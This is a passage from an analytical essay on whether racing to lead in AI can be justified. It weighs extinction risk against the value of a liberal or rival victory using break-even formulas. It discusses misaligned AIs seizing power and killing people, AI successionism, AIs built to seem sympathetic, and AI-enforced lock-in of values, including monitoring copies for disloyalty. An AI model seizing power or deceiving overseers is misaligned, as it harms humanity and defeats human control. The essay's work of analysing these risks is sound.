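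A reader of *Against Maxipok* objected that this depends on the number of groups. If thousands of groups split the universe, their differences average out, most futures have about the same total value, and surviving until the division is again what matters most. If only a few groups split it, their shares matter a great deal. An AI race between two leading powers looks more like the case with few groups.

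But division does not by itself favour the liberal side. Suppose a plural world puts a fifth of its resources to the best uses, while a dictator has a one-in-five chance of devoting everything to them. Leaving smaller benefits aside, both futures have an expected value of a fifth of the maximum, although the first is reliably mediocre and the second is nearly all or nothing. Preferring the plural world on impartial grounds therefore requires a further reason, such as evidence that people who become dictators have worse values than average.

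The other general objection is uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a ceiling or how good the best things are. Averaging a view in which the values of outcomes fall into two clusters with one in which they are spread out gives a spread-out view. Suppose someone deciding whether to race is sure that a liberal victory is worth 1 but gives even odds to two views of the rival. On one, survivors converge and $V_A$ is also 1, and on the other $V_A$ is 0.1. The average is 0.55, which makes the tolerable loss 15%, compared with 33% for someone sure that $V_A$ is 0.1. Being half persuaded of convergence therefore cuts the tolerable loss by more than half but leaves it well above zero.

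That calculation gives a liberal victory the same value on both views. Some ways of comparing moral theories would instead make the stakes so much higher on the valorium view that it would dominate the average even if it is unlikely. MacAskill and Assadi object that, by the same method, the valorium view would lose to a view on which the best use is a hundred thousand times better than ordinary uses, and that view would lose to one on which it is ten billion times better, with no obvious place to stop.

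### What can still be said for Maxipok

The most interesting defence gives up strict Dichotomy. Another critic of *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins that predictably lead away from the best outcomes would leave the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been, so they would themselves count as existential catastrophes. A fifty-fifty split of the universe between a good civilisation and a useless one would be an exception, but a good rule of thumb can have exceptions.

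This defence should worry anyone who hopes Maxipok will restrain the race, because it counts a bad victory as a catastrophe. If a rival's permanent rule is one of those bad lock-ins, $V_A$ is below 0.1, and the liberal state in the running example could give up at least a third of humanity's chance of survival. If a liberal winner would also lock in something that bad, neither victory is worth much, and the best policy is whichever keeps the future open longest.

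A more practical defence is that rivals can agree on Maxipok. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are unlikely to agree on which values should last forever. Such a promise has a lot of potential support. In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill used the American government's value of a statistical life, roughly $10 million, to calculate that Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by 0.1 percentage points. Other participants doubted that a figure used for road and air safety applies to a catastrophe of that size. In a view he called cynical and oversimplified, Tyler John, a researcher and grantmaker, described attempts to steer the long-term future as "longterm power grabs" by people with certain values. But he added that very few people are trying to control the far future, so attempts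 that shift power only later need not compete with anyone seeking it today. Racing to lead in AI shifts power now, so it can't avoid that competition.

I think this defence is right about extinction and AI takeover, which threaten every government, but it fails for the rest of what Bostrom's rule covers. Washington and Beijing could both promise to prevent a permanent world tyranny, but each might see the other as the likely tyrant. The version of Maxipok that rivals can share therefore leaves out what they are racing over. It may still be useful to a state deciding alone, because a government estimating $V_A$ has a strong incentive to favour its own side, and under the break-even rule a small bias permits a large risk.

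### If the danger never ends

David Thorstad, a philosopher, attacks Bostrom's argument from another direction. Reducing the risk of extinction this century saves the whole future only if humanity also survives the centuries after. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts with a simple model in which every century is worth the same amount v and carries the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

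$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}$$

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, humanity's expected future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth of its size is worth a tenth of a century in both cases. People who think humanity is in great danger often cite that danger as a reason to work on survival, but they should expect less value from each extinction prevented.

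The same reasoning reduces Bostrom's estimate of a hundred million lives. Thorstad (2023) explains in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that Bostrom's millionth of a percentage point is a change in the chance of surviving for a billion years. To have even that small a chance, humanity must get the average risk down to around two in a million per century, whereas many longtermists put this century's risk at 15 to 20%.

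Optimists can reply that we live in a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall to almost nothing. If it falls from 20% to 0.1% after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries, but if the perils last fifty centuries, the same cut is again worth only a tenth of a century. Four years before he made his case for an American victory, Aschenbrenner offered an economic reason for hope: as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. *High risk, low reward* answers that technology drives the main risks more than consumption does, and that governments often fail to spend what they should. The paper sets aside the possibility that AI ends the perils by putting civilisation under one controller.

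All this is a serious objection to the claim that survival is astronomically important. It has much less effect on how survival compares with victory. Thorstad models only extinction, but it is easy to add a winner whose values last as long as humanity does. Let s be the chance of surviving this century, r the risk in each later century, and k the average value of a century, given who is likely to lead. The future is then worth

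$$sk\left[1+(1-r)+(1-r)^2+\dots\right] = \frac{sk}{r}$$

Racing changes s and k. If it doesn't change r, r cancels out, just as the size of the future did. Continuing risk reduces the value of preventing extinction and the value of preventing a permanent tyranny by the same proportion. For example, when a rival's centuries are a tenth as good as a liberal state's, the tolerable loss is 33% whether humanity can expect five more centuries or a thousand.

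If the winner's rule is long but not permanent, a higher extinction risk per century strengthens the case for racing. In the earlier example, the rival rules for only a thousand years, each worth a tenth as much as a year after a liberal victory. At a risk of 0.1% per century, those thousand years make up about 1% of the expected future, and the tolerable loss is about 0.3%. At 20%, they make up 89%, because humanity probably won't outlive the regime, and the tolerable loss rises to 29%. The result changes again if one winner would make later centuries safer than the other would, because r then no longer cancels.

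Thorstad's objection does matter to the comparison between future people and present ones. If the future is worth only a few centuries, the people alive now are a noticeable share of everyone who will ever count. Getting new medicines a year sooner is worth about a millionth of a million-year future, but roughly a five-hundredth of a five-century one.

### If creating happy people counts for nothing

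Many people reject the assumption behind the arguments so far, that extinction should be counted as a loss of good future lives. They think it matters how well people's lives go but see no value in creating extra happy people for its own sake. Thorstad notes that this view, usually called neutrality, may defeat arguments based on even astronomical numbers of future lives. Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, defended it in Tremlett's symposium with the slogan "Make people happy, not make happy people". He argued that extinction would be terrible for the billions it killed, but that if humanity survives, its descendants could vastly outnumber those billions, so it is better to make sure that the descendants' lives go well.

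Applied to the race, this view reverses Bostrom's priorities. If there would be $10^{16}$ future lives, his lower figure, and a rival's permanent rule would make each of them worse by one millionth of the value of a life, the total loss equals ten billion lives. That is more than the roughly eight billion that extinction would cut short. If racing adds ten percentage points to the risk of extinction, the expected loss is 800 million lives. If it also adds thirty points to the chance of a liberal victory, the expected gain is equivalent to more than two billion lives, even after allowing for a one-in-five chance that nobody survives to benefit. On this view, a tiny difference between the two regimes is enough to justify a dangerous race.

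MacAskill raised the problem that almost anything a government does changes who will be born, so the people living under a liberal future would mostly be different people from those living under an authoritarian one. Winning the race wouldn't benefit the people in the liberal future, since they would otherwise never have existed. St Jules answered with a "wide" view, on which it is better for Alice to exist with a good life than for Bob to exist with a worse one, even if it would be no worse for neither to exist. The calculation above needs this wide view. On a narrow view, which counts only effects on particular people, the far future counts for almost nothing and $V_A$ describes the remaining lives of people alive now. Most of them would probably still find life well worth living if a rival led. If $V_A$ is 0.9, the tolerable loss is 3%, so the narrow view favours restraint about as firmly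 as the wide view favours racing. St Jules also thinks that preventing bad lives can be good even though creating happy ones is not, and on that version extinction could be better than a future with enough misery in it.

Mogensen thinks neutrality can't be right as a ranking of outcomes. His argument uses four possible worlds, where the numbers are people's lifetime welfare and a dash means the person never exists.

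| | World A | World B | World C | World D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

B and C have the same number of people at the same levels, so they seem equally good. C and D contain the same three people. Mogensen calls D better than C. The levels in both add up to 9, but his argument only requires that D be at least as good. If B were better than A, D would be too. But D is A with one more happy person, which is no improvement according to neutrality. Accepting neutrality therefore means denying that B is better than A, even though B replaces a miserable life with two good ones, and Mogensen finds that absurd.

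St Jules replied that how good an outcome is can depend on what else was available, which would block the chain of comparisons. Mogensen doubted this, because outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them. But he found neutrality "a lot more plausible" as a claim about what people are obliged to do. A government deciding what it ought to do could therefore accept that extinction would make the world far worse, yet deny any duty to bring future generations into existence. It could also hold that, if future generations do exist, it must not leave them under a tyranny it could have prevented.

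## Whether AI takeover would end all value

An asteroid strike that killed everyone would leave nobody to build anything. An AI takeover might also kill everyone, but it would leave machines capable of science, industry and perhaps space travel. Both outcomes have so far had a value of zero in the break-even rule, but a machine civilisation might be worth more or less than that, depending on what the machines wanted and whether they could be happy or suffer. An impartial person has no obvious reason to ignore a machine's welfare, if it has any.

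Some humans might survive a takeover. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) estimates that if misaligned AIs seized power, about half of all living people would die on average, with a 25% chance that nobody survived. Many of those deaths would come from industrial expansion, in which the AIs might boil the oceans or take apart the biosphere for materials. But sparing people would probably delay that expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually reach, so even a faint concern for humans might be enough for the AIs to spare them. Redwood thinks such concern is perhaps 85% likely. One commenter put it at no more than 10% to 15%, partly because training good enough to instil real care for humans would probably have prevented the takeover.

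Billions of lives depend on who is right about this, but the answer hardly affects the value of the long-term future. People living in a shelter, or even allowed to keep the Earth, would have no say over what the AIs did everywhere else.

### Adding machines to the rule

Let $V_M$ be the expected value of the future after an AI takeover, on the scale where a liberal victory is worth 1. If takeover is the only danger, the expected value of racing or of restraint is

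$$PK + (1-P)V_M = V_M + P(K - V_M)$$

Avoiding takeover therefore adds only the difference between K and $V_M$. Racing is better if $P(K - V_M)$ is larger with racing than with restraint, which makes the tolerable loss

$$\frac{K_{\text{race}} - K_{\text{restraint}}}{K_{\text{race}} - V_M}$$

The table applies this to the running example, in which racing raises the liberal state's chance of leading from 0.5 to 0.8.

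| Value of an AI-run future ($V_M$) | Tolerable loss if $V_A$ is 0.8 | Tolerable loss if $V_A$ is 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 3% | 15% |
| 0 | 6% | 33% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 47% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 84% |

Optimism about AI successors makes racing look less bad, but it doesn't make victory more valuable. When $V_A$ is 0.8, K is 0.96 with racing and 0.90 with restraint, so the prize is 0.06 whatever the machines are like. The loss from a takeover does depend on the machines. If $V_M$ is 0, a takeover destroys 0.96, and a state that starts with a 90% chance of survival could let it fall to 84% by racing. At a $V_M$ of 0.5, a takeover destroys 0.46, and the state could let its chance fall to 78%. At a $V_M$ of −1, a takeover destroys 1.96, and the state could go no lower than 87%. If $V_M$ reaches 0.90, racing is better however dangerous it is, because a takeover would be as good as what humanity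 could expect from surviving under restraint. Above that, a person would prefer takeover to survival under restraint, and the rule no longer applies.

Some disasters that racing might cause would leave no machines. One participant in the *Discussion thread existential choices debate week*, a 2025 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the extinction of all Earth-originating intelligence is mostly a risk from future war, and that AI risk is almost entirely about how good the future is if some such intelligence survives, even if every human dies. If half of the danger from racing is a war that leaves nothing and half is a takeover worth 0.5, the average disaster is worth 0.25, and the tolerable loss in the first column falls from 13% to 8%.

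The death toll matters much more on the narrow version of neutrality. If half of all people died in a takeover and the rest lived as well as before, $V_M$ would be 0.5. With a $V_A$ of 0.9, the tolerable loss on that view would rise from 3% to about 6%.

### How good a machine civilisation could be

The usual example of a worthless future is one in which an imaginary AI, the paperclip maximiser, turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Few people expect paperclips in particular, but human values are complicated, and the worry is that an AI that missed them could skilfully pursue something just as pointless. Goals that have nothing to do with good things are also unlikely to produce many of them as a side effect.

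*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a 2024 essay, attributes much of this pessimism to the stereotype. It disputes the assumption that AIs will have alien or random preferences without an extraordinary effort to align them. Its evidence that the stereotype drives people's views is weak, because it comes from an informal Twitter poll. But its objection to the assumption is reasonable, since developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for doing what people want.

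Whether unaligned AIs would be conscious is a separate uncertainty. Someone who is certain that humans are conscious but gives unaligned AIs only a 70% chance of being conscious might discount $V_M$ by 30%. That discount alone would leave $V_M$ far above zero. The AIs might also have richer experiences than ours, or care more about total welfare than most humans do, so the overall adjustment could be upward.

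In a 2018 essay, the alignment researcher Christiano insisted that whether an AI matters morally is a separate question from whether it wants good things. A conscious AI could deserve kind treatment and still be a terrible choice to run the universe. He thought the AI's preferences mattered most for the long-run future, because they would determine what it built. Some people imagine AIs as humanity's children, spreading through space and making some strange art of their own. Christiano thought it just as realistic to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through space and maximising some strange equivalent of profit. He also feared that developers would build AIs so good at seeming sympathetic that anyone who doubted them would look like a monster.

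Still, he thought some unaligned AIs would be good successors, meaning he would rather hand them the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and an aligned AI is worth 1, a good successor must be worth at least 0.9. His argument starts from the golden rule. If we would want an alien species to treat us decently, perhaps we should be willing to let minds like theirs inherit our world when the alternative is a serious risk that nobody does.

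He illustrated this with a deliberately implausible plan. A civilisation simulates the evolution of another intelligent species, checks whether that species would do the same for others, and hands over control only if it would. If every civilisation did this, the cooperative ones would in effect hand their worlds to one another, which seems better than each running a 10% risk of extinction. The plan supports handing power to a carefully tested species that evolved much as we did, but it gives little reassurance about an AI that escapes during a race, because nobody will have selected that AI for kindness.

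Christiano guessed, very tentatively, that unaligned AIs flourishing on their own terms would recover 25% of the value humanity loses by failing at alignment. He said more thought could move the figure to zero or above 90%. Across that range, the tolerable loss in the table's first column rises from 6% to any amount. He still strongly preferred an aligned AI, because it would let humanity keep thinking before making an irreversible choice.

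More recent work disagrees about successors. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are as real as mathematical ones, there is "a decent chance" that an AI capable of moral agency would discover and adopt them, whether or not its designers wanted it to. $V_M$ could then be high even if humans disliked the result. But the immortal dictator in the last section could learn what is good and not care, and an AI might do the same.

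*Eigenism* (2026) denies that a great many happy AIs would make up for losing humanity. It holds that moral weight depends on what an individual adds that others cannot replace, so a hundred trillion generic AIs would only divide the credit for what they have in common. This would make $V_M$ small even if the AIs were conscious and content. The account also gives up the impartial view, since a happy mind would count for less if many others resembled it.

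A takeover could also be worse than nothing. An AI indifferent to suffering might build huge numbers of worker minds that felt pain, if pain was an efficient way to direct them. Redwood Research thinks an AI that picked up odd preferences about people during training could produce a somewhat net negative future. Even a small chance of a very bad outcome can offset much of the expected value of the better ones. If nine takeovers in ten were worth 0.3 and the tenth was worth −2, the average would be only 0.07, and the tolerable loss in the first column would be less than 7%.

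According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), the idea that AIs should succeed humanity has gradually gained support. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay, suggests that believing the successors will be wonderful is one way for people to relieve the tension of building a technology they think could be catastrophic. That doesn't make the belief false. But a government or company that wants to race has a motive to overestimate $V_M$ as well as to underestimate $V_A$, and both errors raise the risk it thinks it can justify.

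### A human dictator with obedient machines

Preventing AI takeover would not guarantee a good future, because a person could use obedient AI to take over instead. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the dilemma that a misaligned AGI could overpower humanity, while an aligned one would give unparalleled power to the people who controlled it, even if they were thoughtless or malicious.

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Tom Davidson leans towards thinking that human takeover would be worse. Evolution rewarded selfishness and cruelty when they were advantageous, whereas developers reward AIs for being helpful and kind, and can watch their behaviour far more closely than a society can watch a child's. He thinks current models already live up to human moral standards better than most humans do.

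But the right comparison is between an AI and a human who would seize the world, which the average AI or human probably wouldn't do. Davidson thinks AI values are much more uncertain than human ones, so learning that an AI had seized power should lower our opinion of it a great deal. But he expects a takeover to show mainly that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, and they might still have given it decent goals. A human who seized the world would probably be unusually callous and manipulative, and might also be sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely for an AI. He allows that some dictators behave badly mostly to gain or keep power, and might behave better once nobody could threaten them.

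Davidson also gives a good reason to doubt his own argument. Future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, such as writing software, that reward success rather than kindness. An AI trained that way might care about efficient progress and well-organised code, and waste much of the future on things with no value to anyone. Commenters in the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* add that neural networks trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards results, have often learned goals quite different from the ones their trainers intended. One commenter thought Davidson was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. That seems the fairest verdict, and it means that the good behaviour of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how an AI would behave after a takeover.

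Another commenter replied that almost no competent human wants humanity extinct, and that as long as people survive under a dictator, something better remains possible. A sceptic answered that every past ruler has needed other people, as Hitler needed an inner circle, but a dictator with advanced AI could replace everyone with machines that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. The commenter doubted that machines would satisfy such a ruler, since most of what people want beyond physical comfort is love, respect or fear from other humans. A ruler who wanted these things might keep subjects alive without giving them good lives.

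Someone who accepts Davidson's conclusion and expects the rival state to become one person's permanent tyranny will put $V_M$ above $V_A$. With a $V_M$ of 0.3 and a $V_A$ of 0.1, the tolerable loss is 52%, compared with 33% when takeover is worth nothing. But the same person also has to consider the possibility of a coup in the liberal state, which would lower $V_L$. If hurrying puts the technology in fewer hands and makes a coup more likely, it lowers $V_L$ further.

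The two values also tend to move together. Someone who thinks $V_M$ is 0.5 because most advanced civilisations end up doing something worthwhile should also expect more value from a human rival's victory. Raising $V_M$ from 0 to 0.5 while leaving $V_A$ at 0.1 raises the tolerable loss from 33% to 84%. If the same optimism also raises $V_A$ to 0.8, the tolerable loss falls to 13%. A very dangerous race is therefore justified only if one expects a much better future under an uncontrolled AI than under a rival government.

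Another argument in the LessWrong discussion supports a higher $V_M$. Extra alignment work changes the outcome only when developers would nearly have succeeded without it, and an AI from a near miss is more likely to have kept some human values. The extra takeovers that racing causes are near misses, since more time would have prevented them, so they may be less bad than the average takeover, though it is hard to say by how much.

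### If someone else would fill the gap

Extinction might not leave the universe empty either. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* lists a civilisation descended from other animals, extraterrestrials and uncontrolled AI as possible replacements for humanity, and warns that they might do worse. *Beyond Existential Risk* accounts for such replacements by measuring the difference that human-originating life makes to the universe, which is smaller if others would have used the same stars in similar ways.

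A series of posts from 2025 tries to quantify this. *Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives its estimate in the title. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI* combines that estimate with a guess that aliens would use those resources about 90% as well as we would. Together, the two figures imply that aliens would create roughly 75% of the value we would have, so extinction would lose only about a quarter of the value that people usually assume.

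In the running example with a $V_A$ of 0.8, a surviving humanity under restraint is worth 0.90. If others would produce three-quarters of that after our extinction, extinction is worth about 0.68, and a state could give up 21% of its chance of survival. A worthless AI that spread through space would still be worth zero, because it would take those resources from the aliens as well as from us, so the tolerable loss in that case would remain 6%. On these assumptions, a war that killed everyone would be far less bad than a takeover.

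Some AIs might destroy humanity without expanding, since killing everyone takes less skill than surviving afterwards. The same model assumes that half of misaligned AIs would spread through space. If the other half left room for aliens, the average takeover in this example would be worth 0.34 and the tolerable loss would be about 10%. Working to make AIs that might escape control less likely to expand could therefore do good even if they defeated humanity.

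This argument depends on the existence of aliens, and nobody has found any. The 84% figure also requires some form of evidential decision theory, which counts what a choice reveals about the choices of similar agents as well as what it causes. Even the most cautious version in the model treats a person as controlling the choices of exact copies elsewhere, which presumably gives more weight to universes with many civilisations. The estimate that aliens would do about as well as humans comes largely from ignorance about both. That is a weak basis for risking the only civilisation known to exist, though it may be a fair starting point.

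A later species on Earth would need less exotic assumptions. By Bostrom's estimate, waiting even ten million years for one would lose less value than a one-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. Suppose there is an even chance that such a species would evolve and build a civilisation, an even chance that this civilisation would survive its dangerous technologies, and that its value would be 0.9 if it did. Extinction would then be worth about 0.23, and the tolerable loss would rise from 6% to 8%. A later species might still evolve after a pandemic that killed only humans, but not after an AI boiled the oceans.

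## Whether the winner's values would last

Extinction is permanent, but people have recovered from many bad governments, so the case for racing needs a reason to think that a rival's victory in AI would be harder to undo. In the earlier example, the tolerable loss falls from 33% to under 0.03% if the rival rules for only a thousand years of a million-year future. Philosophers debated the same point during the Cold War, when people feared nuclear war and Communism.

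### Red or dead

Some anti-Communists said openly that they would rather see the human species end than see Communism win. In *Has Man a Future?*, Bertrand Russell (1961) replied that even if Communism was as bad as its worst enemies thought, later generations could improve it. People had eventually reformed or overthrown many dreadful tyrannies, but nobody could do either in "a world of corpses". He gave the same answer to any Communist who preferred extinction to an anti-Communist victory. His argument works however bad the other side is, as long as its rule eventually ends. He also denied that either side had a right to kill millions of Indians and Africans who wanted no part in the quarrel.

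The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962), who had debated Russell in the magazine *The New Leader*, disagreed with him mainly about the danger. In the symposium *The Cold War and the West*, he denied that nuclear war would probably destroy mankind, and he was convinced there would be no such war if the West was prepared to fight one. He also did not think surrender would be safe, because China might turn on the Soviet Union once it had nuclear weapons, and the West could end up "both Red and Dead".

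Hook also doubted that people could overthrow a victorious Communism. Those who resisted Hitler could look to countries that were still free or at least hostile to him. A Communist government with the world's only nuclear weapons could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or face destruction. Hook expected people to obey out of the same fear that had led them to disarm.

Karl Jaspers, a German philosopher who had lived under the Nazis, gave freedom even more weight. Bousquet explains in *Nuclear existentialism* (2024) that Jaspers refused to accept totalitarian rule as a way to escape nuclear war, and treated the two dangers as equal. He thought a life without freedom was not truly human, so survival under total rule would not save what mattered. Bouvier adds in *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?* (2024) that Jaspers thought the two threats could strengthen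 or balance each other, since he saw the same bomb as acceptable in American hands and monstrous in Communist ones.

Jaspers had already considered in 1945 how long such a tyranny might last. In a passage quoted in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagined dictatorship conquering the English-speaking world from within, leaving no free country outside to liberate anyone. He granted that nobody could enslave humanity forever, but called this "a very distant" comfort, like Plato's idea that in infinite time everything possible will happen somewhere.

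In terms of the break-even rule, Hook mostly argued about how far resistance would lower P, while Jaspers put $V_A$ at about zero. If a rival's rule were permanent and worth nothing, the tolerable loss in the running example would be 37.5%. Russell could have agreed that every year of Communist rule was worthless and still refused the gamble, because he expected those years to be a small part of history. Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international relations who admired Jaspers's book, had another reason to refuse. According to Bousquet, Morgenthau thought that dying for a cause gets much of its meaning from later generations, and that a war that left none would take that meaning away.

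Russell looks right about the tyranny he was discussing, since the Soviet Union broke up thirty years after his book. But he had once expected control of a decisive weapon to last. In a November 1945 speech to the House of Lords, which the book reprints, he hoped for an international body with sole control of atomic energy and predicted that it would be "a self-perpetuating system". He wanted that body to prevent wars, but a tyrant with the same monopoly could also hope to keep it.

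### Why tyrannies used to end

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines what has brought governments down and which of those threats would remain after AGI arrives. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreigners can also weaken a regime just by living better. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A single world government would face neither threat, because there would be no foreigners.

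Rulers also die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan thinks such succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and Communist China. Medicine might remove this source of change by ending ageing, and AI systems do not age at all. However, analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. A longer life would not help a ruler much if he could still lose power in other ways.

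One of those ways is rebellion, which has usually needed soldiers and police to join in or stand aside. Rulers with loyal machines would no longer need their support, as Aschenbrenner also points out. New technology has also brought change. Farming favoured more hierarchical societies, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technology would stop bringing such change once people had invented everything important, and it might stop sooner if one group became so strong that no invention could help a weaker group overtake it.

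### Building a regime that does not change

To keep its values, a regime would first need a record of what its founders wanted, detailed enough to settle cases they had never considered. A written record is not enough. Readers of the Bible, for example, cannot ask its writers about a new technology. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be a digital copy of a founder's brain, or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders.

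A digital mind consists of discrete numbers, so computers can copy it exactly and use the copies to correct one another. Suppose each copy of a number has a one-in-a-thousand chance of damage between checks. A computer that keeps three copies and uses the majority value will be wrong about three times in a million, and one that keeps five will be wrong about once in a hundred million. Computers can protect calculations in the same way, by repeating each step on several machines and keeping the most common answer. If a calculation has w steps, the protected version takes work proportional to $w\log w$, which is feasible even for very long calculations. This only works if the errors are independent. A meteor that hit a data centre would destroy every copy inside it, so the regime would keep copies all over the Earth and eventually in space.

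The regime would then use aligned AI systems to act on those values, because human officials have ambitions of their own. Nobody yet knows how to align very advanced AI reliably, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think solving an easier version would be enough for lock-in. The systems would need only human-level ability. The regime could align them by slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid anyone else to build faster systems. Founders who expected their descendants to disagree with them might also accept AIs that shared most of their values.

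Even perfect storage would not stop an AI's values from changing as it learned about the world. If its values are spread through its habits of thought, as human values seem to be, new experience could alter them. But the regime could always restart an original copy. For a new kind of case, the regime could start several copies, explain the case to each in a different way, let them argue, and take a vote. If each of eleven copies had an independent 10% chance of going wrong, a majority would go wrong only about three times in ten thousand.

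The regime could reset AIs doing everyday work to a tested state as often as the job allowed. If a job needed long experience, more recently reset copies could supervise the experienced one and check its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. If an argument kept changing the copies' minds, the regime could prevent its AIs from hearing it. It could also ban philosophy, or even stop all technological progress so that fewer new situations arose. In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, MacAskill compares such a system to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to give final rulings on the American Constitution.

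Finally, to avoid being overthrown, the regime would have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, founding a state of similar strength, or escaping to parts of space it did not control. At the extreme, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent chips that could probably do at least as much computing as a human brain, and the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Natural disasters would be less of a threat, because asteroids and volcanoes endanger civilisation mainly by filling the sky with dust that blocks sunlight, which machines running on nuclear power would not need.

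Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say that all this is feasible but mostly leave open how likely it is. They assume that alignment is solved and that an institution that wants to keep its power starts with uncontested military and economic dominance. On those assumptions, they are especially confident that values could last for millions of years on Earth, since a regime willing to stagnate could avoid most causes of change. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are less sure about alignment and preventing drift than about storage and suppressing rivals.

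The assumption that alignment succeeds weakens the case for racing less than one might expect. If alignment fails, misaligned AIs are expected to end up ruling the world, and the break-even rule already counts that as a failure to survive. In many of the futures where humans avoid a takeover, they will have learned to align AI. It is harder to assume that the winner would become dominant. A state that leads by a few months may never do so, and a rival that was not dominant could not impose its values on everyone else.

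### From a short lead to a permanent one

A winner could extend its rule in stages, without knowing at the start how to make it permanent. It could first secure itself for a few decades, then use that time to learn how to last for centuries, and so on. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of falling in its first century and then halves the risk every century. Its chance of never falling is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × ..., or about 65%. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, the regime would have only an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years.

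Rulers might begin this process without caring about the far future. AI could speed up technological change and shifts of power so much that human rulers would see many upheavals in an ordinary lifetime. They might have to make society far more stable than usual just to stay safe until they died. Once society was that stable, keeping it so for much longer might take little extra effort.

MacAskill thinks several other ways to make power last could arrive in quick succession. According to Forethought, he sees a more than one-in-three chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years. If explosive technological and industrial growth followed, rulers might be able to live indefinitely and choose the preferences of the beings they created. They might also edit their own minds, so that a religious zealot could become unable to doubt. A group that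 held power for only those few years could use each invention as it arrived to make its control permanent. The race would then matter a great deal even if the winner's lead would otherwise be brief.

MacAskill also describes a kind of lock-in that could happen without a world ruler. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, the groups that first settle them could keep them. These groups might later trade systems or give some away, but the final division would still depend heavily on the first one. Liberal and authoritarian civilisations could then exist side by side for as long as the stars lasted, with neither dominating the other.

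This makes dominance unnecessary, but it also makes a narrow victory less valuable. Suppose the value of each side's territory is proportional to its size, and let q be the liberal state's expected share of space instead of its chance of leading. The break-even rule still applies, so a race that raised q by only a few percentage points would justify little added danger. There is no obvious reason why a lead of a few months on Earth would produce a much larger share of space.

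Nobody knows whether star systems would be so easy to defend. A reader of MacAskill's summary wondered whether immortal regimes with different values would fight until natural selection determined which of them survived. That seems plausible if attackers have the advantage, but if defenders do, a regime could keep wasteful or eccentric values indefinitely because its neighbours could not conquer it.

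### What could still change the values

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical about most of this. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, his 2022 Overcoming Bias review of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values often change. Software does not die either, but it also changes and "consistently rots". Immortality does not help anyone take over the world, since many immortals could compete with one another. Hanson thinks lock-in by a single power would need something like a sudden jump, in which one AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts this will happen.

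The comparison with firms and nations is not very strong, because none of them has been able to bring back its founders to settle a dispute. Software is a better comparison, because old programs often stop working when the machines and programs around them change, even if their own code is intact. Old values, even if preserved exactly, might similarly fail as the world around them changes.

An AI has to understand its goals through other concepts, and those concepts may shift as it learns. Suppose the founders told their AI to preserve democracy, and people later became able to copy their minds. A restarted AI would have to learn about copying before it could decide whether every copy should have a vote, and what it learned might change its idea of democracy. Taking a vote among restarted AIs would remove random errors, but it would not help if the new facts led them all to the same surprising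 conclusion. The founders may never have had a view on this, so it might not be clear whether the AIs had drifted or had understood the goal better.

A regime could avoid such problems by refusing to learn anything new, which is the safest way to preserve its values for millions of years. But it might then fall behind a competitor, or lack the technology to leave Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in one or two billion years. Either could prevent its values from lasting for trillions of years.

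Hanson also expects any civilisation from Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman agree that aliens would be the most likely threat to an otherwise successful lock-in. This helps Russell's argument only if aliens would end a tyranny without killing its subjects. If they destroyed every civilisation they met, they would cut short a liberal future as well as an authoritarian one, and the comparison between the two would not change. The regime might also survive contact if occupied star systems are easy to defend. In about 150 billion years, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, so a regime that controlled its whole neighbourhood by then would face no further threat from aliens.

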